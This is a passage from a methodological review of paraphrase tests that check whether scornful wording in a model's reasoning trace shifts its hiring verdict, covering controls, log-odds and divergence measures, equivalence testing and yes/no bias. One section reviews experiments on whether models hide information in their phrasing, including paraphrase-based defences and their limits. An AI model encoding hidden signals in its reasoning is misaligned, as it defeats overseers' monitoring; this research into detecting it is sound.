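Waiting for the model to produce a neutral step takes a lot of computation. If an acceptable sentence turns up with probability a, the researcher needs 1/a attempts on average. At 2%, that is 50 attempts for each step and 150 for a trace with three of them, before generating any continuations. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of their method, and a paraphrase test needs even more because the sentence must match exact propositions rather than a general meaning such as doubt.

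It also narrows what the test covers. After ten sentences sneering at Dana, the model is unlikely to produce a neutral eleventh, so it will supply neutral steps mainly where its language was already mild. Requiring fewer propositions would bring in more traces, but it would also allow sentences that omit Dana's intent. The remaining steps therefore need written paraphrases. To check whether these can be trusted, the researcher can run both kinds of replacement on the steps where the model did produce a neutral sentence. If the verdicts agree there, the written paraphrases are probably good enough for the rest. If they don't, the results for the most scornful traces will be the least reliable in the study.

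## Controls, measures and statistics

Rewriting "Dana shamelessly hid a previous job, which is clearly damning" as "Dana deliberately did not list a previous job" removes the scorn. It also shortens the sentence, drops a clause and replaces "hid" with "did not list". Every neutral paraphrase makes some changes unrelated to stance, and models often react to them. The control paraphrase, which keeps the scorn, is meant to measure that reaction.

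### Ordinary rewording as a baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, showed how easily a paraphrase control can overturn a result. They used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in which the patient's gender didn't matter. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions when the researchers swapped the gender words, and to 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence. A gap that small could easily be chance, but an auditor who saw only the first figure might well call it gender bias. A version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference.

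They then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a 2025 study that had found models' treatment advice sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. The edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertainty ("maybe", "I think") or added colorful language ("really", exclamations). Testing each of the four edits on each question, with two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, gave 120 comparisons against a paraphrase baseline. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five were for colorful language in the smaller model, and they amount to two effects because several measures picked up the same shift.

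The wording in those two style edits resembles what a neutral paraphrase removes. But the edits changed the style of the patient's story rather than the model's reasoning, and a doctor might reasonably take into account that a patient sounds alarmed.

The baseline paraphrases had to change about as many tokens as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a description, the smaller model changed its answer about managing at home in 6% of cases, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. Comparing a heavy edit with a light paraphrase therefore overstates the edit's effect. Hedging seemed to make the smaller model change its answer to that question 12 percentage points more often than adding one irrelevant sentence about a family member did, but no more often than a matched paraphrase did.

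The researchers measured the size of each edit as the number of tokens it added, removed or replaced, divided by the length of the original. They gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. It almost always succeeded when the target was 5% or less. Above 20%, it succeeded only 22% of the time, and the failures fell short by 27 percentage points on average. Some of the effect of colorful language may come from this shortfall, though half of the paraphrases for the colorful-language edits reached at least 97% of their target.

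If a paraphrase accidentally changes the meaning, the baseline is too high and a real effect may not exceed it. So a result no larger than the baseline doesn't prove that the edit had no effect of its own.

### Three measures of change

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict differs after the edit:

FR = (1/n) Σ 1[v(Tᵢ) ≠ v(Nᵢ)]

Here v(Tᵢ) is the verdict after the original trace i, v(Nᵢ) is the verdict after the edited one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 otherwise. The flip rate is easy to explain, but it misses any shift that does not cross the decision boundary of 0.50, such as a fall in the probability of rejecting Dana from 0.80 to 0.62.

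Sampling can change a model's answer even when the trace is not edited. If a model rejects Dana 80% of the time after a given trace, two answers sampled after that trace will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities directly. If P and Q are the distributions of verdicts before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P‖M) + ½ D_KL(Q‖M),

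where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The fall from 0.80 to 0.62 gives 0.03. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this measure shows the size of a shift but not its direction.

The signed log-odds shift shows both:

Δ = log[p_N / (1 − p_N)] − log[p_T / (1 − p_T)]

Here p_T and p_N are the probabilities of rejection after the original and edited traces, and the logarithm is natural. A negative value means the edit made rejection less likely. The same change in probability produces a larger shift near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a shift of −1.21, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 is a shift of −0.40.

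Some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so the researcher has to count sampled verdicts. If all 20 runs end in rejection, the log-odds of rejection are infinite. A standard fix is to add 0.5 to each count, as Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In this example, the log-odds become log(20.5/0.5), or about 3.7.

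Yang and colleagues found a case where direction mattered. They gave Qwen3 models short biographies from a collection called Bias-in-Bios and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They changed women's biographies to describe men and men's to describe women, and estimated a coefficient β from

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" relative to the baseline, dᵢ is +1 for a change to female and −1 for a change to male, and εᵢ is noise. If both kinds of swap push answers toward "professor" merely because the text has changed, the two pushes cancel when the groups are the same size. The coefficient was about −0.5 for both models, so describing a person as a woman made "professor" less likely.

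This effect was statistically clear, but it changed few answers. In the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7% more answers than the paraphrase did. The models' log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that a shift of 0.5 seldom moved them across zero. With fewer biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significant, but the divergence and the coefficient remained so. An auditor should therefore report the log-odds shift along with the flip rate, because a real shift can affect very few applicants.

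Unsigned measures can also hide a consistent effect. In another reanalysis, changing a person's described race from white to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a "yes" decision by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 contrasts of this kind passed the tests against a paraphrase baseline, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the models' responses were indistinguishable from their responses to paraphrasing. But those tests compared only the sizes of the changes. If paraphrases raise the log-odds for half the decisions and lower them for the other half, while a change of race raises them for nearly all, the sizes could match even though only the change of race has a consistent effect. For tone, the best main measure is therefore the signed shift after a neutral paraphrase minus the signed shift after a control paraphrase.

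### The arms of a full design

A full test gives the model seven versions of the trace, or "arms". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Arm | Dana's step | P(reject) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dana shamelessly hid a previous job, which is clearly damning. | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Original, sampled again | The same sentence | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| Stance-preserving paraphrase | Dana brazenly covered up an earlier job, and that is plainly damning. | 0.77 | 1.21 |
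| Neutral paraphrase | Dana deliberately did not list a previous job. | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Reversed-stance paraphrase | Dana prudently chose not to list a previous job. | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| One changed fact | Dana accidentally did not list a previous job. | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| No trace | None | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The effect of stance is the difference between the neutral and stance-preserving paraphrases, 0.49 − 1.21 = −0.72. Removing the scorn cuts the odds of rejection roughly in half. Comparing the neutral paraphrase with the original would give −0.90, and about a fifth of that would come from rewording alone. The comparison is fair in the amount of editing, since each paraphrase adds, removes or replaces eight words of the original sentence.

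**Original, sampled again.** This arm shows how much verdicts vary without any edit. It matters when the model continues its reasoning or the researcher counts sampled verdicts, because the token probabilities after a fixed trace should not vary. It can't replace the stance-preserving paraphrase. In the MedPerturb reanalysis, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated samples, but 12 of those 14 were not significant against paraphrasing. (The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.)

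**Stance-preserving paraphrase.** A model told to keep the stance of a text may still change it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a model rewrote advice in a different register with instructions to preserve its verdict and stance. Only 36.5% of the responses kept their persona, and 38% of those classed as "Stoic" became "Healer". If the control paraphrases of Dana's trace lose some of their scorn, they will also change the verdict, and the test will understate the effect of stance. The control therefore needs the same checks of meaning and tone as the neutral version.

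Rewording can also lower performance. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested paraphrases of an AI agent's past reasoning that were about as long as the original. The agent's exact successes fell from 68 out of 69 to 59 out of 69.

**Reversed-stance paraphrase.** If scorn makes rejection more likely, approval should make it less likely. Blandfort and colleagues added cues of one line or slightly more to the question, pushing a model toward one option and then, with matching words, toward the other. The cues shifted choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average in three sets of moral questions, while repeating a question shifted them by 1.1 to 2.5 points. In two of the sets, models were easier to push one way than the other in about 40% of the cases where they had started with no clear preference. In those sets, 17.7% and 10.5% of the significant effects went against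 the cue.

A test that only removes scorn would miss both patterns. However, the cues also included a request for a particular choice, so they may provoke more resistance than a change of tone would.

Producing all the arms with the same prompt can keep them comparable. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) did this for comments on translations, using a model instructed to write positive, neutral and negative versions with the same facts, score, main criticism and recommendation.

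The positive control changes one fact, which should change the verdict if the model is using the step. Comparing "deliberately" with "accidentally" in otherwise identical neutral sentences gives a shift of −1.11. Yang and colleagues checked their method similarly by swapping a patient's gender and asking "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. As a negative control, they made patients a year older and asked the same question. This had almost no effect on the answers.

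The no-trace arm checks whether the trace affects the verdict at all, but removing a trace also removes the act of reasoning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) trained a model on harmful medical advice and found that it gave far fewer misaligned answers when it reasoned first. Meaningless text in place of the reasoning seemed to have about half the effect of the reasoning, though that estimate is uncertain. The difference between a trace and no trace may therefore come partly from having any text there at all.

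### When the control turns out to be active

Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, used a control that overturned the author's earlier explanation. In the earlier study, models told to reason in E-Prime, which is English without the verb "to be", gave different answers and did better on some tasks. Jehu-Appiah had argued that a model that cannot write "X is Y" has to spell out how X and Y are related, but had compared E-Prime only with unrestricted English.

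The new experiment added a ban on 20 filler words, including "very", "really" and "just". Jehu-Appiah expected this ban to make little or no difference, since these words play no part in logic. Six models answered 130 questions several times under each of five instructions.

| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 83.0% |
| E-Prime | 86.7% |
| Advice to check assumptions and consider alternatives | 87.2% |
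| No forms of "to have" | 88.0% |
| No filler words | 89.0% |

The filler-word ban produced a larger gain than E-Prime, so losing the verb "to be" can't be the whole reason E-Prime helped. Without the ban as a comparison, the gain from E-Prime would have looked like support for the original explanation. Jehu-Appiah now suggests that any restriction helps by forcing a model away from its habitual phrasing, but that explanation came after the results and still needs its own test. The pattern varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4 gained more from E-Prime than from the filler-word ban, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the ban than without it.

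Instead of editing Dana's trace, a tester could tell the model to reason without evaluative words. If the verdict then changed, the cause could be the missing scorn or the effort of obeying any ban. Banning equally common words that carry no stance would help separate the two. Jehu-Appiah's list would not work as this control because it includes hedges and boosters: "somewhat", "rather", "definitely" and "certainly". Removing those words might even account for some of the improvement, and the experiment could not separate that from the effect of the instruction.

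### Several paraphrases and paired comparisons

There are many ways to write a neutral version of Dana's step, and one of them may contain a word that happens to change the verdict. Several paraphrases of each kind reduce this risk. For trace i with K neutral paraphrases and K controls, the stance effect is

eᵢ = (average log-odds after the neutral versions) − (average log-odds after the controls).

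The overall estimate is the average of eᵢ over all traces. Because the comparison is within each trace, differences between applicants, such as Dana's omission and someone else's missing degree, don't add to the noise.

More paraphrases cannot make up for too few traces. Suppose the true stance effect varies between traces with a standard deviation σ_b, and the log-odds vary between paraphrases of one trace with a standard deviation σ_w. If the paraphrases vary independently, the standard error for n traces is

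SE = √[(σ_b² + 2σ_w²/K) / n].

In an invented example with σ_b = 0.5, σ_w = 0.6 and 100 traces, the standard error is 0.098 with one paraphrase of each kind per trace and 0.061 with six. Adding more paraphrases cannot reduce it below 0.050, because the traces differ from one another.

Jerry Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, not individual paraphrases. For Dana's company, the researcher would repeatedly draw random traces with replacement, keeping all the paraphrases of each trace together. If several traces come from the same application, those traces should also stay together. Treating every answer as independent can make a result look much more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites work in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones.

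Jerry Kaplan also compared pairs of samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. For questions about self-interest, the 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which matches the expected rate of 5%. A paraphrase test can include the same check by sampling the original trace again and comparing the two sets of samples.

The smallest effect a study will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. In the invented example, that is 0.28 with one paraphrase of each kind and 0.17 with six. Halving the smallest detectable effect by adding only traces would take four times as many traces. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for planning the number of questions, and recommends using token probabilities and repeated answers to reduce noise. A researcher who tests hedges, expressives and loaded terms separately should correct for the number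 of tests, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Claims that tone makes no difference

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that tone has no effect, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes this point about developers' claims that a compressed model is equivalent to the original. Singh audited 16 such claims, and none of them came with a preset limit on how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

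An equivalence test starts with a margin within which effects are considered too small to matter. Suppose the researcher sets the margin for stance effects at 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a change in probability from 0.50 to 0.45, or from 0.80 to about 0.77. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −0.2 or lower and another to rule out an effect of +0.2 or higher. Both tests do so at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

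With 100 traces and an estimated effect of −0.05, one paraphrase of each kind gives an interval from −0.21 to 0.11. This interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. Six paraphrases of each kind narrow the interval to −0.15 to 0.05, which is within the margin and supports a claim that tone makes little difference on average.

Effects in opposite directions can still cancel out in an average. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. Scornful wording might likewise hurt some applicants and help others, for instance if the model sometimes overcorrects for its own harshness. The researcher should report how many verdicts changed in each direction as well as the net change.

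For verdicts rather than probabilities, Singh's planning formula is

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m]²,

where d is the share of cases in which the two versions give different verdicts and m is the margin. If 10% of verdicts differ and the margin is 2 percentage points, the test needs 1,546 applications. A margin of 4 points needs only 387. Both figures assume that the true difference is zero, and any real difference raises them.

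A very large study has the opposite problem, because even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which had more than 11,000 paired trials, was large enough for this to happen. It reported the tightest margin its data could support instead of choosing one in advance. Such a margin is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns against treating it as proof of equivalence. The margin shows only which larger effects the data rule out, and if it is wide, the result is inconclusive. Anyone who wants to tell a company that its model's tone is harmless should choose the margin in advance.

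### Asking for the verdict in several ways

Suppose the researcher measures the verdict by asking the model, "Should the company reject Dana? Answer yes or no." If a neutral paraphrase lowers the probability of "yes", the model may have become less likely to reject Dana, or just less likely to answer "yes" in general.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by asking ten recent models 1.35 million questions about 20 moral dilemmas. The prompts in one pair differed by a single word, so that one asked whether the model approved of an action and the other asked whether it opposed the action. A consistent model that answers "yes" to one should answer "no" to the other.

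In Dana's case, let p₊ be the probability of rejection when "yes" means reject, and p₋ the probability when "no" means reject, as in "Should the company interview Dana?" Huang's two quantities are

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

z measures the verdict, and b measures the model's tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the verdict. Suppose p₊ and p₋ are both 0.77 after the stance-preserving paraphrase, but 0.62 and 0.92 after the neutral one. Anyone who asked only the first question would conclude that neutral wording helps Dana. But z is 0.54 after both paraphrases, while b falls from 0 to −0.30, so the verdict is unchanged and the model is only more likely to write "no".

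Some real biases are larger than this. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 with its reasoning off. A pull toward the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a pull toward whichever answer came last accounted for −0.21. With reasoning on, the total was 0.70 closer to zero, so the problem may be milder after a full trace.

Huang found that a model's bias toward "yes" or "no" is largest when its verdict is near 0.50 and nearly disappears when the verdict is close to certain. A paraphrase that moves a verdict from near certainty toward 0.50 can therefore change the bias as well. Comparing two versions of a trace under the same question would largely cancel a constant bias, but not this change.

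Swapping the words and their order doesn't control for everything. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on the yes-or-no questions, at −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied their meanings and order, the model favored the affirmative answer by 0.42. But when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", this preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The preference may therefore come from that pair of verbs, which is another reason to ask the question in several ways.

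In Dana's case, the researcher should ask both whether to reject Dana and whether to interview Dana, reverse the order of the answers, and label the answers with letters in some prompts. The model can also state its decision in its own words for another model to classify. In Huang's experiment, 97.5% of such answers committed to a decision, and two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. This method avoids bias toward the word "yes" or "no", but the researcher has to sample many answers because no single token's probability gives the verdict.

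### What each pattern of results leaves open

| Result | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The original, sampled again, differs as much as the neutral version does. | The difference is sampling noise, or the testing conditions changed between runs. |
| The neutral and stance-preserving versions shift the verdict equally. | Rewording alone causes the shift, the control has lost its stance, or stance has an effect too small for the study to detect. |
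| The neutral version lowers rejection more than the control does, and the approving version lowers it further. | The stance affects the verdict, or the rewriter has removed scorn and content together. The approving version may also have added a claim in Dana's favor. |
| The neutral version lowers rejection, but the approving version raises it. | The model resists praise that doesn't fit the facts, the approving sentence sounds sarcastic, or the neutral version has lost content. |
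| Changing the fact matters, but the stance effect lies within the margin chosen in advance. | Stance has little average effect on these traces. It may still affect some applicants in opposite directions, or return when the model continues its reasoning. |
| Changing the fact matters, but the interval for stance is wide. | The study is too small to tell. |
| Neither the changed fact nor the stance matters. | The model settled on its verdict earlier, ignores the trace, or copies a line that states the answer. |
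| Log-odds shift, but the flip rate does not. | The effect is real but seldom crosses the decision boundary. It may matter more for borderline applicants. |
| The shift appears when "yes" means reject, but not when "no" does. | The edit has changed the model's preference for a word as well as, or instead of, its verdict. |
| Written paraphrases shift the verdict, but neutral sentences generated by the model do not. | The written text is off-policy and disturbs the model, or the generated sentences come from traces whose stance was already mild. |

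## Whether ordinary rewording changes a model's answer

Several experiments have reworded traces without trying to change their stance, usually to test whether models hide information in their phrasing. They give some idea of how much rewording alone changes a model's answers. But most of them measured how often the model answered correctly, which is a poor guide to how often its answer changed.

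### Equal accuracy can hide changed answers

In a 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. The questions came from eight multiple-choice tasks, including school science, algebra, logic and common misconceptions. The traces averaged only four sentences. A language model that couldn't see the question reworded the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. Each time, the original model finished the trace from the reworded beginning and gave an answer. The researchers didn't reword whole traces because the last sentences almost always stated the answer, a problem that Garcia later measured.

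On almost every task, the model was about as accurate with the reworded reasoning as with the original. Lanham and colleagues concluded that the reasoning probably did not help the model through information hidden in its phrasing.

Some of the tasks could hardly have shown an effect. On the easiest science questions, the model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace, and on three of the eight tasks the trace changed fewer than 10% of its answers. The algebra problems are a better test because the trace changed more than 60% of the answers and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%.

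The paraphrases were also fairly loose. In the published example, the model concludes in its original trace that "the only similarity" between light and sound is that both are waves, and picks an answer on that basis. The paraphrase calls them similar because both are waves and adds that they differ in many ways, but it omits "only", which the argument needs. If accuracy held up despite such losses, the model either did not rely on these details or restored them when it finished the trace.

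Equal accuracy does not mean equal answers, as Singh's comparisons of compressed models showed. Suppose rewording turns g wrong answers into right ones and l right answers into wrong ones, and moves s answers from one wrong option to another. Over n questions,

change in accuracy = (g − l)/n and flip rate = (g + l + s)/n.

If rewording changes 80 of 1,000 answers from wrong to right, 80 from right to wrong and 20 from one wrong answer to another, accuracy stays the same although 18% of the answers have changed. Lanham and colleagues counted changed answers when they shortened traces or added mistakes, but for paraphrases they reported only accuracy. *DoubtBench* (2026), which varied prompts rather than traces, reports gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. Adding words of self-doubt to an instruction to check improved one model's results on 551 tasks and worsened them on 514, for a net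 gain of 0.6 percentage points. *Compared to What?* reworded questions rather than traces, and its baseline paraphrases changed about one in seven of a small model's answers.

In 2025, researchers tested whether a much newer model's reasoning contained hidden information by training on paraphrases of it. They took 10,000 mathematics traces with correct answers from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. Then they trained one copy of Claude 3.7's base model on the paraphrased reasoning and another on the original. The two copies solved nearly the same share of a standard set of mathematics problems.

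When the researchers paraphrased each trace one piece at a time, which made the style less consistent, the trained model did slightly worse. The comparison isn't exact, because in the main experiment they discarded traces whose length changed by more than 25%, and here they did not.

The experiment started a debate about how many hidden patterns the paraphraser had left intact. Suppose a model always writes an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into bullet points. A model trained on the result can learn that equations follow bullet points, so the pattern survives in a new form. The researchers replied that their paraphraser standardized the formatting and chose its words partly at random, which should break most such patterns. If it broke at least a fifth of them, as they guessed, hidden information could account for at most five times the measured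 gap in accuracy, or about 7 percentage points, whereas reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50. Another critic suspected that the paraphraser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might detect and reproduce its successor's hidden signals. The researchers thought this very unlikely but agreed that other paraphrasers were worth trying.

The published paraphrases changed the meaning as well as the formatting. In one trace, the original followed a correct calculation with "Let me double-check this computation", but the paraphrase began with "This is wrong." Elsewhere, the paraphraser changed the sine of 30 degrees from exactly one half to "about" one half. A model trained on thousands of such traces still did well at mathematics.

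A researcher can't predict from this how an edit will affect Dana's verdict. Training teaches a model to write in the paraphrased style itself, but a model in a paraphrase test hasn't had that training.

### Rewording in the middle of reasoning

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a stricter requirement, paraphrase invariance. A model meets it if its behavior and performance stay about the same when a paraphraser rewrites its reasoning after every step or every few steps. Models without special training may not meet it, because rewording their reasoning can moderately lower their performance.

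Some of that loss may come from the interruption. In an exploratory trial, the researchers who trained on Claude's traces found that paraphrasing during reasoning seemed to distract the model. Asking it to split its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy by 7%, even without paraphrasing. A test that interrupts a model to insert a neutral sentence therefore needs a control that interrupts it in the same way but puts back the original sentence.

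Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, ran a much larger experiment on nine open reasoning models. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each trace at five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, altered the text before the cut, and had the model continue eight times. The seven kinds of alteration included a paraphrase, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and a correct step written by another model.

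For most problems, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer after nearly every alteration, even a false fact or an unrelated paragraph. On the mathematics problems, the paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to be one of the two harmless alterations.

The paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other alterations changed only the last step, so the comparison is not quite fair. Von Recum and colleagues found a likely reason for the drop. In an ordinary trace, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about the reasoning so far, as in "Wait" or "let me check", compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text. The paraphraser had removed hesitation, turning an opening like "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" into "To solve this problem, I need to find a two-digit number". When the models continued from the paraphrased text, only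 7.6% of the sentences they wrote expressed doubt.

To test whether the loss of doubt mattered, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each alteration in the logic problems. This raised the share of problems that the models usually got right by 3.0 percentage points when the paraphrase came a tenth of the way through the reasoning, but by only 0.2 points when it came nine tenths of the way through. After a harmless step from another model, "Wait" never added more than 0.6 points. These results support the idea that the paraphrase did harm by removing doubt, but "Wait" also prompts a model to keep reasoning. In seven of nine models, the reasoning after a paraphrase was 22 to 62% shorter than in the original trace, though in the other two its length more than tripled. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from less checking, regardless of tone.

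Every model had already solved every problem, so the experiment could detect paraphrases that did harm but not any that would correct failing reasoning.

An ordinary paraphraser removes hesitation without being asked to, so if Dana's neutral version comes from one, it may lose "perhaps" and "I should check the form" along with the scorn. The researcher should count expressions of doubt in the original, the neutral version and the control, and rewrite either of the last two if it has lost them.

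### Set phrases before an answer

The strongest evidence that equivalent wording can matter comes from Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*. They gave LLaMA 2-7B, a small model from 2023, the beginnings of stories. In one, a visitor passes a classroom where Albert Einstein is speaking to a small group. The model continued, "and asked, 'What is he saying?' 'He's talking about the theory of", and the next word was "relativity". GPT-5.2, which saw only the continuation, then paraphrased it, ending with "He's going on about the principle of".

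The researchers compared the log-odds of "relativity" after the two versions. With LLaMA 2-7B, the new words lowered the log-odds in every sample. In 82.4% of samples the drop was more than 1. The average drop in those samples was 2.23, enough to lower a probability from 0.50 to 0.10. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the log-odds fell by more than 1 for 52.9% of samples and rose slightly for 11.8%. The paper does not give the number of samples, but all its percentages are consistent with 17, which would make these figures 14, 9 and 2 samples.

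Next they replaced "Einstein" with "James". The original continuation still made "relativity" more likely than the rewritten one did, by 2.24 on average for LLaMA 2-7B. Huang and colleagues infer that a model can give ordinary words a connotation of the answer to come, and they don't rule out that it does so intentionally.

The sample selection could produce much of the first result. The sample included only stories for which LLaMA 2-7B's continuation reached the answer within 40 tokens, so the original wording was already known to lead to the answer. The rewritten wording was not screened this way. Even if the effect of wording were random, originals chosen this way would tend to beat their replacements. The weaker result for the DeepSeek model fits this explanation, because LLaMA 2-7B wrote the text and the stories were selected for wording that worked with LLaMA. A fairer experiment would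 also collect stories in which the model reaches the answer from the rewritten wording, and then substitute the originals.

Many of the replacements also broke up a set phrase. "The theory of relativity" is far more common than "the principle of relativity". In other samples, "the law of" became "the rule of" just before "universal", and "the Houses of" became "the UK" just before "Parliament". Any model that has learned English should assign the answer a lower probability after such a change. This also explains why the effect persisted after Einstein was removed, since "the theory of" makes "relativity" likely whoever is speaking. Some replacements changed the meaning as well. A photo "published in the" became an image "presented at the", which no longer suggests a newspaper.

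These texts also differ from reasoning traces in the usual sense, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. They are story fragments, with no question to answer and no steps leading to a conclusion.

The experiment does show that the last few words before an answer can strongly affect it for reasons unrelated to reasoning. A forced-answer test keeps those words the same in every version, but when the model continues on its own, the rewritten sentence comes right before the next words. This is another reason to use several neutral versions, which should have different endings.

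Mentioning a possible answer in a trace can also make that answer more likely. A second version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, a study of trace length, includes an experiment with quiz questions whose clues appear one at a time. Naming a person or thing in the trace raised the log-probability of that answer by 12 to 17, without a matching fall for other possible answers. An increase of 12 multiplies a probability by more than 160,000, so these answers must have been extremely unlikely at first. A neutral paraphrase of Dana's trace should therefore not add the words "reject" or "interview" if the original contains neither.

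### Length, order and choice of words

Over a whole trace, neutral versions may be a good deal shorter than the originals, so it matters whether length alone affects the answer.

In the first of two tests in the main version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) had 25 models solve the same problems many times. They then looked for pairs of unedited traces in which a model followed the same plan but used at least one and a half times as many tokens in one as in the other. On a set of mathematics problems, the longer traces of most reasoning models were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate, but they were 1.9 points more accurate in a family of models that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's output. Extra tokens spent checking the work sometimes improved accuracy, while those that only elaborated or restated a point made no difference in any family.

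They then had models rewrite traces in a short and a long form with the same facts and operations, and masked the numbers so the model reading the rewrites could not copy an answer. Across eight sets of questions and four models, the long form usually helped, typically by 1 to 4 points. The rewrites were off-policy. In a pilot test of 335 long rewrites, the first token was never one the model would have produced itself.

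The size of the effect depended heavily on which judge decided that the two forms had the same content. Wang and Reid used a statistical program and a language model as judges. The program tended to reject long rewrites, while the language model tended to accept them, and estimates based on the program's choices were three to four times as large. For one model on grade-school mathematics, the long form raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the program selected the rewrites and lowered it by 1.9 when the language model did. A neutral paraphrase test has the same risk, because a checker that is stricter with one kind of paraphrase can create a difference between the two kinds. The researcher should report how many neutral and control paraphrases the checker rejected, and repeat the analysis with a second checker.

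In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) reordered the words of a trace without replacing any. One model wrote the trace, and the same model or another one read it and answered immediately. The table gives the results for one pairing on 1,500 difficult multiple-choice questions.

| What the model read before answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9% |
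| The words in random order | 69.6% |
| Groups of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| The sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| The full trace | 84.2% |

Shuffling the sentences cost less than one percentage point. Even a heap of disconnected words was worth almost 20 points more than no trace. Wang and Wei measure how much of the benefit of intact sentences comes back when groups of n words stay together:

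GR(n) = [Acc(n) − Acc(words shuffled)] / [Acc(sentences shuffled) − Acc(words shuffled)]

Keeping words together in groups of three recovers (78.3 − 69.6)/(83.5 − 69.6) = 0.63 of the loss from shuffling them individually. Mathematics needed more context. In one pairing on hard problems, shuffling individual words cut accuracy from 76.7% to 28.3%, and keeping them in groups of three raised it only to 43.7%.

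Removing sentences that stated an answer made little or no difference, so the model was not simply copying one. Being about the right subject was not enough either, since Wikipedia passages of about the same length on the same topic barely helped.

These results suggest that in a forced-answer test, the position of the evaluative sentence in the trace matters little. But words and short phrases did matter, and a neutral paraphrase changes both. Wang and Wei did not test synonyms, so their experiment doesn't show that "did not list" would work differently from "hid". It does show that a model can use much of the information in a trace without following the argument. Such a model might respond to "shamelessly" and "damning" even if no step of the reasoning used them.

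Sentence order may also matter more in a judgment than in an exam question. "Dana is well qualified. But Dana hid a job" suggests rejecting Dana, while the reverse order suggests offering an interview.

### Questions on which people disagree

*Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the questions closest to a disputed verdict. Some are about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Others are about which of two explanations better fits some observations. Earlier researchers had picked ambiguous examples, and 100 people had answered each one, so the distribution of answers shows how divided people are.

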